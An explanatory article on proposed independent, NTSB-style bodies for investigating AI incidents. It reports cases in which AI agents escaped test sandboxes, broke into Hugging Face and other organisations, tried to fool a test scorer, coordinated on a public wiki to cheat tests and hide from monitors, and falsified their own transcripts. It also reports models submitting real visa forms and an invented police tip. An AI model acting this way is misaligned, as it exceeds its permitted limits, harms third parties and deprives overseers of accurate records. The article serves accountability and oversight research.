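# Independent investigation bodies for AI incidents, modeled on the NTSB

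## What an accident investigation board does and how the NTSB works

An independent investigation body for artificial intelligence (AI) incidents is a proposed public agency that would investigate how failures involving AI systems happened and recommend changes, but could not regulate the industry or punish anyone. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit that its operator had set, although legal definitions differ. Several bills and papers from 2024 to 2026 propose such a body, usually modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

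The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, along with selected or serious accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. Its highway staff have already investigated crashes of cars under automated control. The agency determines an accident's probable cause, which is its formal conclusion about why the accident happened, not a finding of legal fault. It then issues safety recommendations, which are published requests for specific changes that recipients may decline. The procedure behind these conclusions and recommendations accounts for much of the agency's appeal as a model and some of the doubts about it.

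### One accident, six proceedings

Suppose a chartered jet lands on a wet runway and runs through the airport fence, and two passengers break bones. Six kinds of proceeding could follow, several at the same time and over the same facts.

| Proceeding | Who carries it out | What they would ask about the overrun | What comes of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | The operator of the aircraft | What happened, when and where, and who was hurt? | A completed form, with little analysis |
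| Audit | Auditors from inside or outside the company | Do the brake checks and pilot training match the standard the company is meant to follow? | A list of gaps; auditors need no accident to begin |
| Enforcement case | The regulator, here the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Did the pilots or the company break a rule, and what penalty fits? | A fine, or the loss of a certificate |
| Criminal inquiry | Police, the FBI, prosecutors | Did anyone commit a crime, such as forging a brake inspection? | Charges, or a closed file |
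| Company's own review | The operator or the manufacturer | What went wrong on our side, and what should we change? | An internal document that the company may keep private |
| Safety investigation | An independent board | Why did the jet fail to stop, and what would keep the next one on the runway? | A public report and recommendations |

Now suppose that the pilots obeyed every rule, but the manufacturer's tables of landing distances assumed a drier runway, and the FAA had approved the tables. The FAA's lawyers would find no violation, and auditors would find that the company followed its manual. Safety investigators would still have work to do, because the cause lies in a document that everybody followed correctly. Conversely, if the captain's medical certificate had lapsed the week before, the FAA would have an easy case, but the lapse would probably have nothing to do with the overrun.

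The NTSB's procedural rules also separate investigation from blame. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), its investigations are fact-finding proceedings "with no adverse parties", and their purpose is not to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. The board's separation from punishment has one exception. Under the U.S. Code, it also hears appeals from people whose certificates the FAA has suspended or revoked. This court-like job has little to do with its investigations, and a body for AI would have no obvious reason to copy it.

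### From the first call to the recommendations

The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* describes a sequence of phases that overlap in practice, so investigators may still be waiting for logbooks while they study the weather. The first phase is notification. Staff take calls at all hours, and the head of the relevant office decides what kind of response to launch. The U.S. Code requires the board to investigate every civil aircraft accident, but the board chooses its highway cases. After a major accident, a team travels to the site under an investigator-in-charge, who runs the field work even when a board member is present.

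The duty to preserve evidence starts before investigators arrive. The operator must preserve the wreckage, cargo and all records, including the flight data and cockpit voice recorders, until the board takes custody. Nobody may disturb the wreckage except to free people, to protect it from further damage or to protect the public, and anyone who has to move it should first sketch or photograph where it lay. The operator must also keep its internal reports and memoranda about the accident until the board says otherwise. For an AI system, evidence preservation would mean keeping logs, model versions and settings unchanged so that others can study the incident.

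Once the board is in charge of an investigation, it has the first right to the evidence, and it alone decides how to test it, who runs the test and who may watch. Congress has widened these powers as machines have changed. In 2018 it added electronic records to the things investigators may inspect. In 2024 it let the board demand recorded data from operators and manufacturers, and from a manufacturer's suppliers and parent companies. The board can also demand whatever information it needs to read the recordings without relying on the manufacturer's interpretation, and design data good enough to run its own simulations.

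The NTSB has about 400 employees, too few to include an expert on every engine, so it uses a party system in which companies and unions with technical knowledge help gather the facts. The investigator-in-charge chooses organizations whose people or products were involved and that can send qualified staff. After an airline accident, the parties generally include the FAA, the airline, the pilots' and flight attendants' unions, and the makers of the airframe and engines. Only the FAA is entitled to be a party. Lawyers and representatives of insurers or claimants may not serve, and as far as practicable, parties must not send anyone directly involved in the accident.

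The parties work in groups, each led by an NTSB specialist, and must disclose information to the board. A party that withholds information can be removed from the investigation. If a party reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must tell the investigator-in-charge and hand over the findings, including any privileged passages. Investigators can therefore use a review that the company could otherwise have kept private.

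According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the parties check the factual reports for accuracy and then take no part in the analysis or the writing, though each may submit its own proposed cause and recommendations for the public file. The weakness is that the companies that know most about the machine also have the most to lose, and they spend months alongside the investigators. The ban on drafting offsets some of this. The mix of parties probably helps too, since an engine maker and an airline seldom want the same finding and each can challenge the other's account of the facts.

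The board can compel cooperation by subpoenaing witnesses and evidence, including medical records and personal electronic devices. If someone refuses, it can sue in federal district court, which may punish further refusal as contempt. In some cases the board also holds a hearing where witnesses testify under oath and only board members, board staff and the parties may ask questions.

The factual reports then go into a public docket, a file that anyone can read. A company may mark pages as trade secrets, and the board must then give the company a chance to comment and at least ten days' notice before releasing them. But the board may release them when it needs them to support a key finding, a recommendation or the probable cause.

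Staff write the draft report. In the largest cases, the five board members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, debate the draft and vote on the probable cause in a public meeting. Parties and victims' families may not address the board there. In most cases, an office director signs the report under delegated authority. A staff memo in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *National Transportation Safety Board Reauthorization* (2022) puts the number of reports that the board itself approved from 2016 through 2020 at 99, or about twenty a year, while the agency handles well over a thousand new accidents and incidents annually. That ratio suggests that a similar body for AI is unlikely to hold a full board inquiry into every incident. The 99 reports took an average of 20.3 months from event to release. Since 2024, the board has had to explain to Congress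 any report that takes longer than two years and provide an update every 90 days.

The NTSB can send recommendations to regulators, manufacturers, states or companies. The Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, must reply in writing within 90 days, accepting the recommendation in full or in part or refusing it, and must give reasons for anything the department will not do. The board publishes the request and the reply. The 90-day rule does not cover private companies. NTSB staff keep in touch with recipients and press for adoption, but beyond that the agency can rely only on its reputation.

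### Apart from the FAA, and out of damages suits

The FAA writes and enforces the civil aviation rules, certifies aircraft and operators, and runs air traffic control, according to *How NTSB aviation accident investigations work* in the magazine Airways. Almost any airline accident can therefore raise a question about the FAA's own work. Congress created the NTSB in 1967 and placed it in the new Department of Transportation for administrative purposes. It removed the board from the department in 1974 because, according to the House committee memo, the department's rules and operations affect the safety of the whole system, and an accident may point to deficiencies in that system.

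Several provisions protect the NTSB's independence. The Secretary of Transportation may take part in an aircraft investigation when the department's duties require it, but neither the Secretary nor any other federal agency may help determine probable cause. The board's investigations normally take priority over those of other agencies. It loses that priority only if the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, determines that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident. The FBI then takes the lead, though the board may continue its own investigation. The board also submits its budget requests to Congress and the White House at the same time, and no other agency may require that it approve them first.

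The U.S. Code bars litigants from using any part of a board report as evidence in a suit for damages over the accident. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines this report as the one containing the board's determinations, including probable cause. A litigant may obtain a cockpit recording only if a judge reviews it in private and decides that a fair trial depends on it, and the judge must then restrict its use to the case.

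Victims can still sue and prove their case with their own experts and evidence, but they cannot read the board's conclusion to a jury. Defenders of the rule usually argue that an engineer will admit more to an investigator if the admission cannot become an official verdict against the employer. But the rule protects only the report, and the underlying facts remain open to anyone who can find them by other means. A company's lawyers therefore still have some reason to worry about what its engineers say, as an AI developer's lawyers would.

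### The collision near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet from Wichita was approaching Reagan National Airport when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. The board met to vote on January 27, 2026, almost a year later. According to the NTSB (2026), the investigation put more than 19,000 pages into the public docket and produced 74 findings and 50 recommendations.

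The board attributed the probable cause to the regulator, the FAA. Shepardson reported for Reuters, in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*, that the board concluded the FAA had let helicopters travel close to the airport with no safeguards to separate them from airplanes, and had failed to review its data and act on recommendations to move the helicopter traffic. The FAA has a right to take part in every such investigation, but it has no vote on the cause. If it had one, the board would probably have worded that conclusion differently.

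The regulator and the operator are responsible for emergency measures, and they did not have to wait a year for the board's report. In May 2025, a Black Hawk came too close to the same airport and two passenger jets had to abort their landings. This was a near miss, an event that could have become an accident but did not. CBS News' *Army wants to resume training flights* recounts that the FAA then formally suspended the Army's training flights in that airspace. The board's slower work is to explain why the danger had persisted, and it found years of warnings that were not acted on.

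The Army also ran its own inquiry. Investigators finished it in May 2026, but the public saw it only in October, when the victims' families distributed a copy, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026). The investigators attributed the collision to "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management". They also moved toward the board's position on equipment, recommending that Army crews flying over dense cities carry receivers that show them nearby traffic. An internal review can reach uncomfortable conclusions, but in this case the organization under review held on to them for five months.

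### A recommendation from 2008

Most aircraft in busy airspace must already carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position. ADS-B In receivers pick up those broadcasts, show pilots the traffic around them and give spoken alerts. The board simulated the Washington collision with such a system and found that the jet's crew would have heard warnings 59 and 35 seconds before impact. AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act* quotes the head of the Air Line Pilots Association comparing about a minute of warning with the 19 seconds the crew had. ADS-B In depends largely on other aircraft broadcasting, and the Black Hawk was not, partly because of an equipment failure and partly because its crew had permission to fly without broadcasting.

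Since 2008 the board has recommended making ADS-B In compulsory, but the FAA has never required it, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*. After the collision, the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025. The bill would require ADS-B In by the end of 2031 on aircraft that must already carry ADS-B Out, and it would narrow the military's exemption from broadcasting. The Pentagon withdrew its support, and in February 2026 the House voted 264 to 133 in favor, one vote short of the two-thirds needed under the fast-track procedure.

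House leaders had their own bill, the ALERT Act, which left more to FAA rulemaking and allowed more room for military exceptions. The NTSB declined to support the first version. After House members revised the text with the NTSB's technical help, the agency said in its March *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) that the required actions, "when completed", would address its recommendations. The House passed the revised version 396 to 10 in April.

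On November 17, 2026, the transport committee leaders of both chambers announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out. Funk (2026), in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, reported for the Associated Press that the military provisions were unresolved. They were still unresolved in early December, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. If Congress does not pass a bill before its term ends in early January, lawmakers will have to start over. The FAA administrator has said the agency could act without Congress but would prefer direction from it.

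Objections over cost and security help explain the eighteen-year delay. Sam Graves, who chairs the House transport committee, wanted relief for small private aircraft, and AVweb's *Moran, Cruz Urge House Action on ROTOR Act* describes the cost of the equipment as a main obstacle in the House. The Pentagon had security reasons for not broadcasting where its helicopters were. Board members do not write the rule, so they can recommend what the evidence supports without settling such objections, but the people who do write it are free not to act on the recommendation.

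The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) reports 15,682 safety recommendations to more than 2,500 recipients and traces many features of today's aircraft, cars and trains to them. An agency has reason to look useful in a budget request, and the total does not show how many recipients complied. Still, this influence is plausible for a body that has been issuing recommendations since 1967.

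### Size and cost

The board has $145 million in funding for fiscal 2026, enough for 445 full-time equivalents. In April 2026 it asked Congress for $187 million for fiscal 2027, but the additional $42 million is a one-time sum for moving its headquarters, and the operating budget and number of posts would not change. The board had 416 employees at the end of September 2025, down from 445 in fiscal 2024, after departures and a federal hiring freeze. About 74 percent of its funding goes to pay.

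With that staff, the agency leads or supports more than 1,300 new domestic investigations a year and assists with about 450 abroad. Only 133 of its positions are in aviation safety and 49 in research and engineering. So few people are enough because the parties to an investigation supply much of the technical labor. Anyone using the NTSB's budget to estimate the cost of an AI body therefore has to consider who would supply that labor in AI investigations.

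### The terms an AI inquiry needs

Investigators of an AI incident would also need counterparts to the wreckage and the recorders. The model is the trained program at the center of an AI system. It is made up of weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The developer is the company that trains the model, and a deployer is a company that uses it in its own product or work. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to act over many steps, for instance by editing files or sending email. A log is a computer system's record of what happened on it and when. A transcript records a single run of an AI system, including its inputs, outputs, tool use and, if the company keeps it, the system's written reasoning.

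The board takes custody of the recorders after an air accident, whereas the developer or deployer normally keeps the logs, transcripts and weights after an AI incident. The company whose AI system was involved usually writes the first public account of the incident.

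## Why developers' own incident reports cannot be checked

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a list of cases in which its models had acted on live websites in ways nobody had asked for. In one test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form and submitted it. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department in May and August, and the department processed none of them. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder.

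An incident report like Anthropic's is written by the company whose system was involved. The police and the State Department have confirmed the parts they could see, and neither has contradicted Anthropic, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the account is complete.

### The argument, step by step

Outsiders cannot check a developer's incident report when the developer holds the evidence, whereas an airliner crash at least leaves wreckage they can see. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that after Anthropic contacted Philadelphia police, they searched their tip records and found one web form, which a filter had marked as spam. The sender had left the name and contact fields blank. The explanation for the form came entirely from Anthropic. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the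 model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen pages, and its instructions barred it from logging in but did not mention submitting forms.

Developers also have reasons to report late, narrowly or not at all. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which are exactly the facts a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. Arnold and Llerena add, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Even a company acting in good faith, which searches as far as seems reasonable and has its lawyers review the wording, will probably publish less than an outsider would have, and its staff may sincerely think the account complete.

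The last premise is that an outsider cannot tell a full account from a selective one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this precise:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text | full account) / P(text | selective account)

If a thorough company and a selective one would both write "we found three incidents", reading that sentence should barely change a reader's estimate of how thorough the company was. Companies seldom invent their own failures, so the admission is good evidence of at least three incidents. But it doesn't establish whether there were only three, why they happened, or whether the company's fixes will work.

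So even a true report cannot be relied on for those points. This does not show that self-reports are false, and assuming that every one is a cover-up is as unjustified as assuming that every one is complete.

### Incidents that nobody notices, or notices late

Nobody can cite an incident that was never detected. The closest examples are three Anthropic incidents that came to light only because OpenAI had a worse one. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, within a day, the search found that Claude models had reached the real internet and broken into the systems of three organizations,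 although their instructions described a simulation with no internet access. In one case, they got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

The earliest of these break-ins dated from April, and the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed them. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He is a critic, but the dates support his claim, and Anthropic concedes that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped.

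Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs, which used AI agents, missed a break-in. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic's staff found a batch that the search had overlooked. Anthropic disclosed in September that the batch contained a fourth break-in, from January. By then the company had scanned about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web, which doubted in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that many other developers could do the same. Developers that do not search for incidents will have none to report. When KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* appeared in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped containment. Meta has since disclosed an incident of its own.

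Anthropic took 72 days to find the Philadelphia tip, which its model sent on July 18. It found the tip on September 28 and told the police nine days later, on October 7. The police department calls the delay "unacceptable" in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The harm was slight only because the department's spam filter stopped the message before any investigator read it. At first, Anthropic was not looking for this sort of event. According to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* and the company's own posts, its review began with hacking tests. Anthropic later widened it to tests that deliberately allowed internet access and to milder misbehavior.

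### What the law makes reportable

A developer may know about an incident and still have no duty to tell anyone. Three laws matter most here.

| Law | In force | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | A "critical safety incident": tampering with or theft of weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage); loss of control that causes death or injury; or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
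| New York, RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | The same, after amendments that adopted California's definition | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Since August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay; the accompanying code of practice sets 2 to 15 days |
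| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Originally due in August 2026; in 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules | The same "serious incident" | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares these definitions and notes that the European one covers harm that has already happened but not near misses. Three of California's four categories also require actual harm. The fourth, deception, does not, but all its conditions must be met at once. Arnold and Llerena tested the Hugging Face breach against those conditions and found each uncertain. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or may just have used every means available to finish the task. The condition about test design was arguably met, because nobody had designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company. The increase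 in catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. Arnold and Llerena also point out that a developer must know whether a model was deceptive before the duty to report begins, yet learning this often takes an investigation.

California officials reached the same conclusion. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office added that lawmakers had not meant SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. SB 53's testing exclusion applies only to deception, and only in tests designed to bring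 it out, though KQED described the law as expressly excluding the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* records that OpenAI notified the European authorities of the breach. A second OpenAI incident shows what can happen where no duty to report exists. From May 2026 the company's agents used DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers, as a message board, making more than 15,000 edits in which they swapped ways to cheat on tests and hide from human monitors. Outside researchers discovered this in late August. Reuters' *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected* cites two people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that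 no US law required OpenAI to disclose anything, and that the European Commission had received a report but would not say when. LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards* quotes OpenAI's defense that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behavior, which was accurate for the United States but also convenient for the company.

The public would learn little even from a report that met the threshold. Arnold and Llerena find that existing laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. California exempts the reports from public records requests, and even lawmakers' copies may have passages blacked out as trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). Citizens will get a yearly summary with the names removed, the first of which is due January 1, 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions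 Code*).

Under the wording of SB 53, neither the visa applications nor the police tip would count as an incident, since nobody was hurt and neither raised the risk of catastrophe. On the day Anthropic published its list, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies that they must disclose incidents immediately. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) noted that the task force named no penalty for not doing so. Federal agencies then issued voluntary guidance that would probably cover the visa applications, because it includes agents that take significant uninstructed actions against their operator's controls, even if no outsider is affected.

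### Narrow reports and false ones

Anthropic stated that its July account covered only cybersecurity tests, so the account would have left out the visa applications and the police tip even if the company had known of them. Readers in August could not judge what had happened outside those tests. Casar had asked how many times in the past year a model in use inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorized container, and whether the company had told anyone, but he got no answer. He also asked for the logs, writing that without them "no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" the company's assurance that its normal safeguards would have prevented the break-ins. Anthropic said it withheld most of the transcripts to protect the organizations its models had attacked, and it promised METR access to all the transcripts. In October it again left most of the affected organizations unnamed, at their request.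 The State Department supplied the figure of 20 visa applications.

OpenAI said it left the wiki out of its account of the Hugging Face breach because the two events were unrelated. That may well be right, but someone could have read an accurate report on the breach without learning that other OpenAI agents had been coordinating on a public website two months earlier. OpenAI also set the limits of the outside inquiry into the breach.

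A company's account of an incident can be wrong even if the company hides nothing. In July, Anthropic judged that the break-ins involving its models were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. It mainly blamed test machines that someone had left connected to the internet, and it warned that its account might change. According to The Next Web, the September assessment kept that explanation but added two faults in the models' conduct: they had read the evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on, and they had continued the task even when doing so could cause harm. Only someone with the transcripts could have made this correction. Microsoft also had to correct its explanation of a 2023 intrusion into its systems.

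A clear case of misreporting comes from automated driving. On the night of October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise left out the dragging both when it described the collision to reporters and in its first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator. In meetings with officials, Cruise staff tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and did not mention the dragging aloud. A law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

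California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, saying it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this, saying it had shown the department the whole video. In 2024 the company agreed to pay the federal safety regulator $1.5 million. It then admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine. Most of what Cruise described had happened, but the report was false because of what it omitted. Such omissions can make a false report hard to tell from a narrow one.

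### Four checks that already exist

Penalties should discourage outright misreporting, and they may discourage a company from withholding an incident that the law clearly covers. Cruise was punished for a false report within about a year, and SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the certification company AI CERTs. But a prosecutor has to prove the falsehood, which was easier in the Cruise case because the crash happened on a city street, with an injured woman and emergency crews at the scene. SB 53 also excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Lawmakers removed the independent audits that might have supplied proof, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Penalties do nothing about incidents that the developer never detects,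 and they may even discourage companies from looking for them, because the duty to report begins with discovery.

Victims sometimes have their own evidence. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, five days before OpenAI said whose models were responsible. The wiki kept a public history of every edit. Such records can show that a company reported an incident late or not at all, and can contradict a false account of what reached the victim, but they show much less about why the incident happened. About half the accounts on the wiki had names suggesting OpenAI, but anyone could have chosen those names. Until OpenAI confirmed the link, the researchers had to rely on server logs and the timing of visits by its staff. Victims also cannot see who else was affected, and some never notice their own break-ins, like the two organizations that learned of theirs from Anthropic.

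Whistleblowers do better when a company stays silent, because they can reveal what it knew. Reuters relied on insiders for its account of the wiki incident, and some of them also said that legal advisers had resisted a wider inquiry, which OpenAI denied. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, SB 53 would protect employees who report false or misleading statements about the management of critical risk. An employee could also point out that a report's scope was too narrow. But employees cannot disclose an incident that nobody in the company noticed, and when an insider and a spokesperson disagree, the public again has no logs to check their accounts against.

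The remaining check is the damage to a company's reputation if it is caught hiding an incident. That damage is real, since OpenAI said after the wiki story that its disclosure practices needed to expand. But if silence carries a 5 percent chance of exposure, and exposure would do ten times as much damage as disclosing, the expected damage from silence is still only half as large. Exposure is likely when the evidence is on a public website and unlikely when it is on the developer's own servers, so the deterrent is weakest where outsiders have the least ability to check. Anthropic's October list is some evidence that developers don't disclose only out of fear of exposure. The police would almost certainly never have connected a message in their spam records with an AI company, and Anthropic told them anyway. It was then publicly rebuked, which other developers will have noticed.

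## An outside inquiry by invitation: METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, 2026

None of those four checks gives outsiders access to a developer's own records. OpenAI allowed this once, in the summer of 2026. Three researchers spent six days on its premises studying the records of the agents that had broken into Hugging Face, and on August 26 they published a 91-page report. Their inquiry is probably the closest trial so far of an independent AI investigation, although OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact anything that was not already public.

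### The breach

In early July, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw to break into a piece of software. Tens of thousands of agents ran in parallel. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. It had also switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. Some of the agents escaped the test environment. They exchanged messages on an improvised message board, reached the internet, and from July 11 to 13 worked their way into Hugging Face's production systems. In its own technical report, published the same day as the outside one, OpenAI states that the agents ran commands on 41 of the server units that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

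OpenAI did not know that its own agents were the intruder when it contacted Hugging Face on July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced a break-in. It asked, as an ordinary customer, whether the intruder had accessed its data. Two days later, an alert about odd activity on OpenAI's own systems led its staff to files that the agents had stored on a third company's platform. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI server. The link between the two events is one of the best-supported facts in the case because it is based on records that the two companies kept separately.

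### The terms

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the terms of their work in detail, with OpenAI's prior agreement. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and took part under a contract with METR. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free computing credits and used about $400,000 worth.

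The agreement of July 29 listed seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehavior?

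The first six questions resemble ones that METR had publicly proposed for any such inquiry. OpenAI asked for the seventh. It is a sensible question, and the answer was yes, but it is the only one that directs attention to something built by people outside OpenAI.

OpenAI set the period the inquiry covered as June 26 to July 13. It said a model first gained administrator access on June 26 to the internal package server where the agents later built their message board, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on July 13. OpenAI could redact any information that was not public, except a general account of the scope and terms. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. Their private report quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty, so the published version paraphrases the rest.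 According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. One of the noted removals concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model. In an NTSB investigation, the board makes the final decision on what to release.

The agreement left out much of what an accident board would normally want to explain. The investigators could not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security damage went, how the behavior had arisen in training, or whether the company's own inquiry and planned fixes were adequate. They also could not ask whether the breach was part of a wider pattern of incidents, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after July 13, was also out of scope.

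### How two days became six

The original plan was for two days on site. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts of its own choosing. The investigators asked for more and received about 200, along with the full contents of the message board, which arrived late on the final day. In the draft they handed in on August 1, they wrote that they could not reach confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data was.

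Two days later they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data and said they could proceed without it if the report described the gaps. OpenAI took the second option, saying the full data would take too long to assemble. But it invited them back for August 5 and 6, and during that visit they found a way to measure the gaps.

The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the point where each was written. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face. The agent found the author of only three of these, and a more thorough search by OpenAI later raised that to six. OpenAI then tried to trace about 300 messages about the attack and succeeded with only a quarter of them. The transcripts it had selected evidently covered a minority of the attack. OpenAI invited the investigators back again for August 15 and 16 and gave them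 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple text search for the message board's address. This brought the total to about 1,300.

On this third visit the investigators discovered that agents had falsified some of their own records, which an earlier scan for deception had missed. If OpenAI had held to the original two days, the published report would have lacked one of its most important findings and would have rested on perhaps a third of the relevant activity. OpenAI deserves credit for testing the gap itself and then filling most of it, though it was free to do neither.

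### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

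The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the exercises have targets that cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. The trouble began when agents given such exercises searched widely for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any exercise without solving it. But they had read the paper and assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the answer improperly. They spent most of the following days trying to fool that scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. According to the investigators, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could simply have submitted the answers.

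One agent handed out several hundred assignments. Others volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own runs so that the rest could learn from the results. When the attack on Hugging Face started, more than 90 percent of the agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours soon joined it. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few held back in some way, and the agent that had found the first working Hugging Face credentials vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this manipulation. These objections rarely changed what the agents did. A scan of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none did.

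In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, agents falsified entries so that the record shows a different action from the one they took. All the examples the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones, since a successful forgery might leave no trace. Air accident investigators seldom have to consider whether an aircraft altered its own flight recorder, though recorders can be damaged or fail.

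### What they checked, and what they took on OpenAI's word

The investigators are careful to write "OpenAI stated" or "OpenAI attested" where they had only the company's assurance.

| Statement | What supports it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The transcripts cover the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity | Tracing 100 random messages to their authors | Agents that never posted on the main board would not show up |
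| The order and timing of the agents' actions | Estimated times, tested against about 139,000 known ones; the median error was 12 seconds | Errors of hours near the start or end of some transcripts |
| The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13 | Transcripts, which agree with Hugging Face's account | Little |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | An AI classifier's reading of every transcript | Wrong labels, which the investigators could only spot-check |
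| OpenAI handed over the transcripts unredacted | OpenAI's word; the investigators noticed no sign of redaction | A careful removal might leave no sign |
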